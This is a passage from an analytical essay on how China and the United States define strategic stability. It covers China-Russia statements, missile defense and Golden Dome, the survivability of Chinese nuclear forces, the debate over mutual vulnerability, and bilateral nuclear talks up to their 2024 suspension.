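Falling behind in technology is a particular worry in this way of thinking. Many Chinese people believe that backwardness invites attack, a lesson they draw from the Opium War, which began in 1839. Li calls this an indigenous Chinese idea of strategic stability, even if people don't use that term. American calculations include only weapons that a country has deployed or plans to deploy, since only those could affect a decision to strike in a crisis. Chinese calculations also include the knowledge of how to build a weapon, because a country with that knowledge can deploy the weapon later. China, for instance, developed a neutron bomb but decided not to deploy it. By this reasoning, an American research program could reduce stability even if it never produced a usable weapon. Li says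 that nuclear dialogues between the two countries have ignored this worry entirely.

Chinese officials accuse the United States of pursuing "absolute security" (*juedui anquan*, 绝对安全), meaning that it seeks its own safety by removing other countries' ability to retaliate. Roberts describes the position they fear as "freedom to attack" combined with "freedom from attack". If the United States no longer feared retaliation, it could use force against any country, and Chinese and Russian officials think it might do so to promote democracy and bring down governments. The accusation therefore involves both the narrow and broad meanings of stability, since losing the ability to retaliate would expose China to political pressure as well as nuclear attack.

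### What Beijing has called destabilizing

China and Russia issued further statements on global strategic stability in 2019 and 2025. The diplomats Ma and Polyanskiy (2019) sent the 2019 statement to the United Nations in *Letter dated 7 June 2019 from the Permanent Representative of China*. The 2025 statement is the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement by the People’s Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025). China set out its own position in November 2025 in a white paper, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), which repeated its no-first-use pledge.

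| Document | Main things named as threats to strategic stability |
|---|---|
| China–Russia statement, June 2016 | Seeking decisive military advantage; missile defenses in Europe and Asia; long-range precision weapons; weapons in space |
| China–Russia statement, June 2019 | Seeking "absolute security"; American withdrawal from the treaties on missile defense and intermediate-range missiles; global missile defense; an arms race in space; possibly, military uses of new technology |
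| China–Russia statement, May 2025 | Alliances expanding near the borders of nuclear powers; missiles based abroad; allies' long-range strike weapons; Golden Dome; weapons in space; sharing nuclear weapons with allies or promising to defend them with such weapons; AUKUS, the military partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | A "massive" American nuclear stockpile and changing nuclear policies; Golden Dome and other missile defenses; intermediate-range missiles in Asia and Europe; military uses of space, cyberspace and AI |

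Only the 2016 statement includes a definition. In 2019 the two governments reaffirmed its principles, and in 2025 they said they were acting in the spirit of their earlier statements. Nearly everything on their lists is military, and much of it would also worry a strategist who used the narrow American meaning. In 2025, for example, they objected to combining weapons that could destroy another country's missiles with defenses that could stop the missiles that survived. They also called the link between offensive and defensive weapons a central principle of strategic stability, as the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1990.

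They wrote more about alliances in 2025 than in the earlier statements. They called the expansion of alliances near nuclear powers' borders one of the most pressing strategic risks, both because missiles might follow and because alliances could exert pressure and threaten "core security interests". They added that efforts to reduce nuclear risks could not succeed for long while some participants encroached on the core interests of others. They thus made political restraint a condition for reducing nuclear risks, much as Zhao had described a year earlier.

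The white paper is closer to the narrow meaning. Its general account of strategic stability never defines the term, but the main paragraph on threats to stability covers nuclear policy, missile defense and new military technology. The government criticizes American alliances in Asia mostly under regional security. It also objects that some countries are cutting supply chains and restricting access to technology, but as damage to arms control and nonproliferation. A Chinese diplomat who wanted to argue that export controls threaten strategic stability would find more support in the 2016 definition than in the white paper.

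### A test: American forces near Taiwan

Suppose the United States sends two more aircraft carriers, several squadrons of fighters and hundreds of anti-ship missiles to the area around Taiwan. It adds no nuclear weapons, and nothing it sends can find or destroy China's nuclear forces. Whether this is destabilizing depends on how strategic stability is defined.

| Meaning of strategic stability | Destabilizing? | Reason |
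|---|---|---|
| No reason to use nuclear weapons first or build more of them (usual American meaning; Li's school) | Not by itself | China can retaliate as well as before |
| No armed conflict between nuclear powers | Unclear | The buildup might deter a war or provoke one |
| Comprehensive stability (Men's school) | Probably | It strains the relationship, though improvements elsewhere could outweigh it |
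| Respect for China's political system and core interests (the leaders' meaning, according to Zhao) | Yes | Beijing regards Taiwan as a core interest |
| The China–Russia definition of 2016 | Yes | China would see a threat to its security and feel forced to respond |

The first answer is open to doubt because conventional forces are hard to keep separate from nuclear ones. In his essay for Kim, Li points out that some Chinese nuclear missiles are difficult to distinguish from conventional ones, and that the two can share command facilities and supply systems. An American attack on conventional missiles might destroy nuclear ones by mistake. If the new American forces could strike missile bases on the mainland, Li's school would have reason to call the buildup destabilizing. A looser American definition than Acton's would also treat the temptation to use nuclear weapons to avoid losing a war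 over Taiwan as destabilizing.

Under the 2016 definition, the buildup is destabilizing if another country might see it as a threat and feel forced to restore the balance, even if it does not affect nuclear weapons. The new American forces would still count as destabilizing if their only purpose were to defend Taiwan.

The same definition applies to China. If Beijing doubled its forces opposite Taiwan, Japan could see a threat and respond with a buildup of its own. China's silos might also count as destabilizing, since American officials say they must respond to them. But in practice, Chinese officials apply the broad definition one-sidedly. They regard Taiwan as a domestic matter, and the government wrote in the white paper that "A stronger Chinese military always adds strength to the world's peaceful forces." Zhao likewise finds that Beijing considers its own military growth inherently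 stabilizing and blames instability entirely on American aggression.

### A bargaining device, or the view of a weaker power?

A one-sided definition is useful to Beijing in negotiations. If strategic stability includes Taiwan, alliances and respect for Communist Party rule, Beijing can refuse to discuss its warheads until Washington makes concessions on the rest. Payne and Dodge dismissed Chinese references to strategic stability as lip service, and this bargaining advantage is a more specific reason to be suspicious of them. Zhao writes that China could demand an end to what it sees as attacks on its political or economic system before agreeing to arms control talks. Roberts complains that China has rebuffed every American president since the Cold War who tried to improve the strategic military relationship. Zhu (2024) writes in *Talk, Talk, Talk* that Chinese officers did offer a dialogue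 in 2017, but they wanted it to cover politics, economics and technology too, and the Americans refused.

The main reply is that a country with far fewer nuclear weapons has good reason to care about its opponent's intentions. China cannot judge its safety by counting weapons alone, because many of its own might not survive an attack. For years it relied partly on hiding how many it had, so it would have given up more than the United States in a narrow dialogue that began with exchanges of data. Thomas, in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, reports that Chinese scholars also worry that if Washington will not accept that China should be able to retaliate, it may be considering a first strike. Li has long argued that a belief in nuclear superiority makes the United States more aggressive in general. On that view, the political relationship is part of the nuclear danger, and leaving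 it out of the talks would make them less useful.

This reply explains why China worries about intentions, but weakness cannot fully explain the broad meaning, because Russia endorsed the same definition in 2016 with an arsenal about as large as America's. Shinji Yamaguchi, a China specialist at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, notes in *中ロ「戦略的安定に関する共同声明」について* (2025) that China's approach also has something in common with that of the Soviet Union, which was no weaker than the United States in nuclear weapons for much of the Cold War. Governments in Moscow and Beijing may have favored a political definition because they feared American pressure on their rule, whatever the size of their arsenals.

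If the broad meaning came only from weakness, China should have become more willing to discuss nuclear weapons separately as its arsenal grew. Zhao reports that officials have instead become firmer that political questions must come first. That favors the bargaining explanation, but relations with Washington were also getting worse in those years, which would have made a frightened government more insistent too. Chinese leaders may sincerely believe that political hostility is the main danger and also find that belief useful in bargaining.

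The Chinese position has allowed at least one narrow agreement. In June 1998, China and the United States announced that they would not aim their nuclear weapons at each other, even though they had not settled their dispute over Taiwan. The promise was easy to make because either side could retarget its missiles quickly and neither could check whether the other had. An agreement that limited forces or opened them to inspection would be a much harder test of whether Beijing can separate nuclear weapons from the rest of the relationship.

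## Unequal arsenals, missile defense and mutual vulnerability

Any agreement to limit nuclear forces would have to deal with missile defense. American officials have long described their interceptors as protection against a few North Korean missiles, while Chinese specialists see them as a threat to China's ability to retaliate. For *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) interviewed experts in Beijing and read more than sixty articles from a Chinese military journal. They found that missile defense worried China's strategists more than any other American capability. Both views can be reasonable, because interceptors that would stop very little of a large force's retaliation would stop most of a small force's.

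### The same defense against two arsenals

Suppose a country has *N* warheads, and a fraction *s* of them survives a first strike. It has *W* = *N* × *s* left to fire in retaliation. The side that struck first has *I* interceptors and fires *m* of them at each incoming warhead, and each shot has a chance *p* of destroying its target. It can shoot at *I*/*m* warheads before it runs out of interceptors, and any warheads beyond that number arrive unopposed. A warhead that it does shoot at arrives only if every shot misses, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)^*m*. The expected number of arrivals is:

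max(0, *W* − *I*/*m*) + min(*W*, *I*/*m*) × (1 − *p*)^*m*

Suppose a country has 40 warheads and 10 survive an attack. The other side has 44 interceptors and fires four at each incoming warhead, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting. That is enough to shoot at 11 warheads, so the defense can shoot at all 10. Each warhead has a 1 in 16 chance of getting past all four shots. On average about 0.6 warheads get through, and there is a 48 percent chance that at least one does.

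With 600 warheads, 150 survive. The defense shoots at 11 of them and probably stops 10, so about 140 arrive.

| Warheads before the attack | Survivors | Expected arrivals | Share of survivors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.6 | 94% |
| 83 (able to reach the United States in 2015, according to Cunningham and Fravel) | about 21 | about 10 | 50% |
| 410 (estimated for China's ICBMs in 2026) | about 103 | about 92 | 10% |
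| 600 | 150 | about 140 | 7% |

These results are illustrative, not estimates of a real war. In every row the defense stops nine or ten warheads. An American official can truthfully say that such a defense could not protect the United States from 600 Chinese warheads, but for a Chinese planner with an arsenal of 40, nine or ten would be nearly all the warheads left to fire.

The number of interceptors is close to the real one. According to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, the Pentagon decided in 2013 to have 44 in place by 2017. GAO (2024), Congress's auditing office, put the fleet in Alaska and California at "over 40".

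The survival rate and the chance of a hit are invented, and the formula overstates how well the defense would work in two ways. It treats the four shots at a warhead as independent, but interceptors that share a flaw will tend to miss together. In the extreme case, where all four hit or all four miss, five of the ten warheads would arrive on average. The formula also leaves out decoys, light objects that look like warheads in space. If each of the ten warheads came with one perfect decoy, the defense would face 20 targets with enough interceptors for 11, and almost five warheads would get through.

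Real interceptors may do worse than this. The American Physical Society's *The "Golden Dome"*, a summary of a talk on the technology, quotes a panel of physicists who concluded in 2025 that the existing system could not reliably stop "more than the simplest attacks" by a few unsophisticated missiles. The panel expected this to remain true for 15 years.

Chinese planners also have to consider how American forces might change over that time. If the United States had 440 interceptors instead of 44, the force of 600 would land about 47 warheads instead of 140. If American forces became better at finding and destroying Chinese missiles on the ground, so that only one warhead in 20 survived, about 20 would get past 44 interceptors and about two would get past 440.

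### How much of China's force would survive

The survival rate is the hardest number to estimate. In 2006 the American professors Keir Lieber and Daryl Press put it at zero, calculating that a surprise American nuclear attack could completely destroy either China's retaliatory forces or Russia's (as summarized by Blair and Yali, 2006).

Wu Riqiang, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, rejected the result for China in *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations* (Wu 2013), objecting that it assumed perfect American intelligence. He argued that the United States could not be confident of destroying every Chinese weapon. He later built a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to test how China would have fared against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured".

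These two conclusions are compatible, since neither country could be sure whether Chinese retaliation would succeed. Wu, in *Certainty of Uncertainty*, calls this "first strike uncertainty" and argues that China has relied on it for deterrence. A president who attacked the force of 40 warheads would face a 48 percent chance of at least one nuclear explosion in the United States, which might be enough to deter the attack. But Wu adds that the uncertainty has to be high enough, and a somewhat better defense or first strike could lower it.

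Cunningham and Fravel counted China's weapons and asked experts what it needed, but did not calculate a survival rate. In the mid-1990s, only about 20 Chinese missiles could reach the continental United States. Their liquid fuel made them slow to prepare, and an attacker could hit them or the fuel stores before launch. By 2015, about 40 missiles could reach the continental United States, and another 20 could reach Alaska or Hawaii. Some of the older missiles carried three warheads each.

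The experts disagreed about how much retaliation would be enough. Wu thought a chance that one missile would get through was still enough. Another expert wanted American leaders to be certain that China could strike back, and a third wanted at least ten missiles to get past American defenses. With the made-up figures above, getting ten through would take about 81 warheads, almost exactly the number China had in 2015.

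A Chinese participant in an unofficial dialogue proposed a stricter rule: China should have 100 more missiles than the United States had interceptors. Arithmetic gives this rule some support. Once more warheads are coming than a defense can shoot at, each additional interceptor stops about a quarter of a warhead. If only a quarter of China's force survives a first strike, China must build about one warhead to make up for each additional interceptor. If half survived, it would need to build only half as many, so hiding its missiles better would let China build fewer warheads.

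In the mid-2000s, China began to deploy truck-mounted, solid-fueled ICBMs, which can leave their bases and do not need fueling before launch. Experts told Cunningham and Fravel that the main obstacle to a disarming American strike was poor intelligence about where the missiles were, not the speed or accuracy of the weapons. The missiles could become more vulnerable if AI made their launchers easier to find.

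Wieninger (2025) places the three new silo fields, which became public in 2021, in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia. Their locations are known, but an attacker that needed two warheads for each of the 320 silos would have to use 640, more than a third of the deployed American warheads that can reach China. Unless the attacker knew which silos were empty, it would have to target those too.

Silos also suit a country that plans to fire before an attack lands. If China could launch everything on warning, its survival rate would be close to 100 percent, and even the force of 40 would land about 30 warheads instead of 0.6. Launching on warning is a cheap way to defeat a missile defense, but it makes a false alarm much more dangerous.

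When Cunningham and Fravel did their interviews in 2014, China's submarines contributed least to its deterrent. Many of the experts they interviewed admitted that American and Japanese forces could hunt the submarines down. One said that they would add nothing to the deterrent until they were much quieter, which would take several decades. China's submarine-launched missiles now have a longer range, which should help because the submarines can threaten more of the United States from nearer to home.

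### China's case against American defenses

Chinese specialists worry less about the present number of interceptors than about the lack of any limit on it. In 2002 the United States left the treaty that restricted such defenses, and each administration since has chosen its own number. George W. Bush planned 44 interceptors on American soil. Barack Obama cut the plan to 30 and then went back to 44. By the time of the first Trump administration's missile defense review, the plan was for 60 in Alaska alone, and CBO's *Costs of Implementing Recommendations of the 2019 Missile Defense Review* priced an option to raise that to 100. The interceptor fleet had not grown much by 2024, but a country that needs ten years to build up its missile force has reason to plan for the larger fleet.

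China also objects to U.S. radars in allied countries. The United States has put a powerful radar in Kyoto Prefecture, Japan, and strengthened Chinese suspicions when it offered South Korea a missile defense battery. Such a radar can track Chinese missiles as well as North Korean ones and help tell warheads from decoys. This raises *p*, the chance of a hit in the formula, even with the same number of interceptors. Two scholars at a Chinese military institute wrote that the system might also help with surveillance and preemption, which would lower the survival rate too.

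Most of the experts whom Cunningham and Fravel interviewed ranked American long-range conventional weapons second. An American president might be more willing to use these than nuclear weapons. One expert imagined the United States destroying a Chinese nuclear missile, claiming to have mistaken it for a conventional one, and then doing the same thing again and again. China would have to choose between losing its deterrent piece by piece and breaking its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

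Few of these specialists expect an American first strike. In a summary by the Union of Concerned Scientists (2009), Li Bin and Nie treat one as inconceivable. Their biggest worry is that American leaders will feel they have an advantage and use it to coerce China. Wu supports this fear by citing Henry Kissinger, who told a National Security Council meeting in August 1971 that the United States had some ability to disarm China, and that while it lasted, "we can use it to regulate their actions in local situations".

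The remark is good evidence that one very senior American once thought this way. It does not show that the advantage worked, or that any later administration planned to use it. But it explains why China can take only limited comfort from a technical failing in the interceptors. An American president who wrongly believed in the defense might take more risks, and some of the Beijing experts worried that a defense could cause an arms race just because people thought it was effective.

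### Golden Dome in late 2026

Trump strengthened this argument in January 2025, when he ordered a defense against missile attacks "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries". The first two categories plainly include Russia and China. The program became Golden Dome, led by General Michael Guetlein of the Space Force.

Guetlein has since described a more modest goal. He said in September 2026 that the priority was defending against a "coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The Pentagon plans to link existing defenses by 2028 and add new technology, including directed energy weapons such as lasers, by 2035. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that an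 official said in November that the first working version was due in the summer of 2028.

The most contentious part is a layer of interceptors in orbit. In August, Guetlein announced that 12 contractors had passed a first round of ground tests, and flight tests will begin in 2027. The Pentagon has not committed to building the layer. Guetlein told Congress in April that it would not produce interceptors to hit missiles early in flight unless it could do so affordably (Defense One, 2026).

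Guetlein puts the program's cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with the space layer making up about 70 percent of the system's acquisition cost. Without that layer, the total would fall to $448 billion. Guetlein's and the CBO's estimates are for different systems, and the Pentagon has refused to brief the CBO on its own design.

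Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but later funding is in doubt. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for about $17.5 billion, nearly all of it outside the regular budget. Senate appropriators proposed about $9.8 billion in November and demanded an independent cost estimate. Guetlein had warned in August that the dispute over funding could cause the program to fail.

For China, the stage due in 2028 may change little. A defense against a handful of missiles would stop only a few warheads in a retaliation of a hundred or more, and if China keeps its promise not to strike first, it would not launch a decapitation attack. The orbital layer would matter more, because an interceptor that hits a missile while its engine is still burning destroys all its warheads and decoys together. Adding decoys would not help, so Chinese planners would have to fire more missiles at once or use missiles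 whose engines burn out faster.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* quotes the CBO's judgment that its hypothetical system could not "fully counter a large attack" of the kind Russia or China might launch. The CBO added that the strategic effects would depend on how capable an adversary thought the defense was. China's government called Golden Dome a threat to strategic stability two years before any part of it is due to work.

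### The American replies, and why China is building

The United States usually answers that its interceptors in Alaska and California are for North Korea, and possibly Iran. This is convincing for the existing fleet, since 44 interceptors are far too few to stop today's Chinese force. It was less convincing when China had 20 vulnerable missiles. Trump's order has weakened the answer again, because Washington can no longer say it wants to defend itself only against small states.

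Americans can also point out that China is developing missile defenses of its own. Experts gave Cunningham and Fravel several reasons for them, from stopping a limited conventional strike on nuclear facilities to protecting cities. Li argued for using them to defend nuclear sites. Defending missile bases would help more of China's missiles survive a first strike without reducing American retaliation, while defending cities would reduce it slightly. If China had 44 interceptors like those in the example, and a quarter of the roughly 1,670 deployed American warheads that can reach China survived a Chinese first strike, about 407 of those 418 warheads would still arrive. China's tests make its objection to missile defense look less principled, but the two countries are still in different positions.

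A more damaging reply is that China's buildup has outgrown the defenses that supposedly caused it. The United States has had a little over 40 interceptors for years. Even the strict rule that China needs 100 more missiles than the United States has interceptors would require fewer than 150. In 2014 the highest figure that Cunningham and Fravel thought plausible, based on their interviews, was 200 missiles able to reach the United States. China now has an estimated 410 ICBM warheads and even more launchers. Even if the 150 or so warheads assigned to the new silos do not exist, the remaining 260 exceed the strict rule's requirement. Golden Dome cannot explain the silos either, because China was building them at least three years before Trump ordered the program.

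Survivability could still have been the motive, since China could have been preparing for a larger American defense, or for better American sensors and conventional weapons. Before the silo fields came to light, Talmadge (2019) judged in *China and Nuclear Weapons* that China was improving its forces mostly to make them more survivable. Defense Priorities (2022), a Washington think tank that favors military restraint, similarly concluded that the larger buildup was meant to secure a second strike so that Washington could not coerce China, especially over Taiwan.

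That explanation is already partly political, but it differs from Zhao's. If China fears coercion because its missiles might not survive, it should feel safe once it has enough missiles that would. If Zhao is right that Xi expects a larger arsenal to win general respect for China and its political system, no particular number of surviving warheads would be enough, because whether China was satisfied would depend on how Washington behaved.

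China still keeps most of its warheads in storage, which suggests that fear of a sudden attack does not fully explain its new weapons. A government that expected such an attack could quickly make its force safer by fitting more of its existing warheads to mobile missiles and sending them into the field.

The desire for survivable forces probably explains the kinds of weapons China has built better than the number. Mobile missiles, early-warning satellites and silos that absorb an enemy's warheads all make sense for a country worried about a first strike. The scale and speed of the program fit Zhao's account better, though much of his evidence about Xi's aims is indirect.

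The next few years could help show which of the two explanations is right. In the example, a Chinese force of 1,000 warheads, the Pentagon's forecast for 2030, would land about 147 even against 440 interceptors. That is slightly more than a force of 600 would land against 44 interceptors. If China kept building well beyond 1,000 while American defenses and counterforce weapons stayed limited, survivability would be a poor explanation for the buildup. But if the United States builds a large orbital defense, both explanations predict more Chinese missiles, and outsiders may never be able to tell which was right.

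### Should Washington acknowledge mutual vulnerability?

Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote a Chinese expert who complained that something must be seriously wrong with the relationship if the United States could not answer "so simple a question" as whether it accepted mutual vulnerability. The question is difficult for Washington because accepting mutual vulnerability would make it hard to justify damage limitation.

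*Engaging China on Strategic Stability and Mutual Vulnerability* (2022), by George Perkovich, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the United States should acknowledge mutual vulnerability with China. Perkovich noticed that neither supporters nor opponents of doing so had defined the term. He proposes that two countries are mutually vulnerable when neither can physically stop the other from inflicting damage that outweighs whatever they are fighting over. This definition is stricter than saying that each can land some warheads on the other. It also makes vulnerability partly a matter of judgment, because leaders must decide what Taiwan, for example, is worth.

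He mainly argues that mutual vulnerability exists whether or not Washington admits it. Both countries are rich enough to build weapons that would overwhelm any defense, so neither can escape it for long. Denying this encourages leaders to take reckless risks and waste money, and gives each side a reason to keep building. Admitting it should turn American and allied governments toward conventional defenses, which they are more likely to need. If China still refused serious talks after that, other countries would have better reason to blame it and to support a stronger response.

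The analyst Matthew Costlow, whom Perkovich quotes, denies that acknowledging mutual vulnerability means "recognizing reality", because a state can change that reality by what it chooses to build. But the hypothetical defense in the CBO's estimate would cost $1.2 trillion and still could not fully stop a large Chinese attack. The United States could also try to limit the damage by destroying missiles before launch. Costlow is right that such choices affect the outcome, but so do China's, and it can respond with more launchers and better hiding places.

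His other objection is that China would take the statement as a sign that Washington meant to sacrifice any interests that conflicted with China's. According to Perkovich, many Japanese defense specialists share this worry. He quotes one of them, Masashi Murano, who expects that Beijing would feel freer to be aggressive with conventional forces and that the United States might have to make large concessions on its own military posture.

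This reasoning rests on the stability-instability paradox, which Wu traces to the strategist Glenn Snyder. If both sides are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, they have less reason to fear that a smaller conflict will turn into one. China might then attack Taiwan, or use its coast guard to push Japan out of disputed waters, believing that American nuclear weapons no longer mattered. Japan depends on those weapons for protection, so greater nuclear stability between Washington and Beijing could make it less safe.

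Perkovich replies that Murano himself conceded that China would probably become more assertive "regardless of what Washington says". Chinese leaders already suspect the United States of seeking superiority and the end of Communist Party rule, so they would have to be very naive to change their military plans because of a friendly declaration. If the paradox is true, China gains its freedom of action from having missiles that survive, and it would have those missiles even if Washington said nothing. Allies who fear pressure from China's coast guard need ships and conventional defenses to resist it.

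This is persuasive about the declaration but less so about the policy that might follow. An American government that accepted mutual vulnerability might stop paying for weapons that threaten Chinese missiles, and Japanese officials might think those weapons had helped restrain Beijing. There is some evidence that Chinese strategists are confident about fighting below the nuclear level. The strategists Cunningham and Fravel studied thought the stakes in any likely conflict were too low for either side to risk nuclear war. They also thought the United States would not use nuclear weapons first, because its conventional forces were stronger. That second reason becomes less reassuring as China's conventional forces improve.

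As part of his remedy, Perkovich wants the allies to strengthen antisubmarine warfare, which would help defend Japan and Taiwan from attack submarines. But the same ships and sensors could also find the submarines that carry China's nuclear missiles. Chinese officials could reasonably doubt that the United States had accepted vulnerability while it was helping Japan hunt for part of China's deterrent.

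Perkovich admits that his definition cannot remove the danger of unequal stakes. If China cares more about Taiwan than the United States does, it may expect the Americans to back down first, even though each country can devastate the other. Either side might also fire a few nuclear weapons, hoping the other would not retaliate. Acknowledging mutual vulnerability would not prevent this, though Perkovich hopes it would remind both governments how badly such a gamble could end.

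Supporters also disagree about whether to ask for something in return. Perkovich would prefer a joint declaration but expects Beijing to refuse to make concessions in exchange for an American admission of fact, so he recommends that Washington go first. In 2013, Wu proposed a bargain in which the United States would accept mutual vulnerability, adopt a no-first-use pledge or something close to it, and limit its missile defenses and long-range conventional weapons. China would promise not to enlarge its stockpile and announce a maximum size. Since then, China has more than doubled its stockpile and the United States has started Golden Dome, so each would now have to give up a program it has already begun.

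## How the two meanings fared in talks before 2026

From 2004 to 2019, American and Chinese specialists met in the "China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics" dialogue, a Track 1.5 series, meaning unofficial talks that government officials attended in a private capacity. If the two sides disagreed about strategic stability only because they had learned different vocabularies, this much discussion should have brought them together. Santoro and Gromoll (2020) reviewed the whole series in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*. Both had taken part and Santoro had helped organize it, so they were not neutral judges.

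### Fifteen years of unofficial talks

The Pentagon and the State Department supported the dialogue, and a Pentagon agency paid for almost all of it. Participants usually met twice a year, alternating between Beijing and Hawaii. The Chinese partners were two research institutes, one affiliated with the military and the other with the foreign ministry. Scholars and retired officials took part alongside serving diplomats and officers. China's missile force sent nobody to the first few meetings. Later its officers sat against the back wall and rarely spoke, and eventually some presented papers.

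The participants spent four or five years on the meaning of basic terms. Chinese delegates looked alarmed when Americans talked about strengthening deterrence, which sounded to them like blackmail. When Americans proposed strategic stability as a goal, the Chinese delegates wondered whether Washington wanted to freeze the balance of power and stop China's rise. They later explained that they had not fully understood what President Obama wanted to discuss when he invited China to official talks on strategic nuclear weapons.

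The meetings also exposed at least one dangerous misunderstanding, even though the two sides had no shared definition of strategic stability. Some Chinese participants thought that destroying American satellites would calm a conflict, because American forces rely on them so heavily that Washington would have to back down. The Americans replied that such an attack would greatly escalate the conflict and might even justify a nuclear response. The Chinese participants seemed incredulous, and both sides began to take the subject more seriously.

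About 80 people attended the eleventh Beijing round in August 2017. Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro (2017), in *Check Your Expectations*, reported that the two sides still had no common definition but were noticeably closer. Many Chinese participants now used the narrow, nuclear meaning comfortably. One Chinese speaker said Americans tended to prefer the narrow view and Chinese the broad one, but chose to speak about the narrow one.

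The Chinese had a particular reason to welcome the term. For years they had asked the United States to accept mutual vulnerability. Senior American participants told them that it was already an "objective fact", but that no president could say so to Congress or to allies such as Japan. The most Washington could offer was a commitment to strategic stability with China. According to Santoro and Gromoll, the Chinese seemed somewhat satisfied that this could count as a tacit admission. Some of the apparent agreement on what the term meant may therefore have been agreement that it was a useful substitute for "mutual vulnerability". That agreement also proved fragile, as the first Trump administration soon largely stopped using the term.

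The Americans suspended the series in 2019. Their Chinese partners had failed to hold a Beijing round in 2018 or 2019, and the delegations they sent to Hawaii had become less senior. Above all, the Chinese government still refused to begin the official talks that Washington had wanted from the start.

Chinese participants gave different reasons for this refusal over the years. They said the arsenals were too unequal, the Americans would press China for information about its forces, and nuclear weapons would become the centerpiece of the relationship, as they had been between Washington and Moscow. Later they said official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. By the mid-2010s, several of them openly favored official talks, but one admitted that Beijing "was not listening to us". This fits Zhao's finding that China's nuclear experts have limited influence on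 its leaders.

### The dispute over scope in 2017

While the experts were growing closer in 2017, the two militaries could not agree on what a dialogue should cover. Chinese officers offered a broad dialogue that year, and the Americans refused it. Zhu, who directs American studies at the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank, writes that Washington had also proposed a narrower definition for use in dialogue, which Beijing declined. Zhu does not say exactly when this happened.

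The definition would set the agenda, and a broad one could have brought in almost any dispute between the two countries. Zhu says only that the Americans preferred a narrower focus. In the unofficial dialogue, they said they wanted to prevent misperceptions that could lead to an arms race or a war.

Zhu also gives inexperience as a reason why Beijing avoids official talks. After military reforms and many personnel changes, some of the officers now responsible for the subject do not know the traditional concepts well. If the people who had learned these concepts during fifteen years of Track 1.5 meetings were no longer in charge, much of the benefit of those meetings would have been lost.

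### Official talks, 2021 to 2024

President Biden raised strategic stability with Xi in a video meeting on November 15, 2021. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the next morning that the leaders had agreed that "we would look to begin to carry forward discussions on strategic stability" (transcript in Brookings Institution, *Readout from the Biden-Xi Virtual Meeting*, 2021). He cautioned that discussions with China were much less mature than the formal American dialogue with Russia.

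The Chinese accounts of the meeting did not confirm this. Saalman found in *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control* that they called for "open and frank dialogue" and fair competition without using the term "strategic stability". Sullivan may still have described the conversation accurately, since governments often leave things out of their summaries. But China had not publicly committed to the talks he announced.

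In January 2022, Fu Cong, who led the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, told reporters, "Strategic stability goes beyond nuclear" (BloombergQuint, *China Calls on Nuclear-Armed Nations to Focus on AI, Space*). He wanted the five recognized nuclear powers to discuss missile defense, outer space, cyberspace and AI, according to the ministry's summary, *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2022). This agenda was broader than the American one but still mostly about military technology, and neither account of his remarks includes Taiwan in it. A five-power forum would also have kept China from having to face the United States alone.

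The two governments held an official consultation on arms control in Washington on November 6, 2023, their first in nearly five years, according to *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023). The State Department said it had stressed greater Chinese openness about nuclear weapons, practical steps to reduce risks, and the need to avoid an unconstrained arms race.

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the talks, *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023), differs greatly from the American one. It lists the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, along with export controls and outer space, but not China's nuclear forces. It also calls for mutual respect and for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security". A senior American official said after the talks that Washington had learned nothing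 new.

At the same meeting, the Americans proposed notifying each other of missile launches, setting up a crisis hotline and taking steps to avoid clashes in space. On May 15, 2024, Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's top arms control official, told senators that China had not given a substantive response and had declined another meeting (Liang and Kuramitsu 2024, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*).

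China had also proposed a treaty on no first use. Jenkins said she knew of the proposal but that several government agencies would have to consider it. She also questioned how China's no-first-use policy fitted with its growing arsenal. Another American official, Vaddi, said Washington would not "shy away" from discussing the treaty, according to Arms Control Today's *Biden Arms Policy Stays Course Despite Buildup*. Neither government had taken up the other's offer.

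### The suspension

On July 17, 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China would "hold off" discussing another round of talks. He said American arms sales to Taiwan and other actions against China's core interests had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere". He also said China remained willing to talk, but the United States would have to respect those interests first. The ministry's official text, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024), places all the responsibility on Washington.

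Arms sales only partly explain China's refusal to meet. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) lists four packages that the State Department had approved since the November meeting, worth just over $1 billion in total. The department approved nearly two-thirds of that amount in June, after Jenkins had told the Senate that China was refusing to meet. But Congress had also provided $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan in April.

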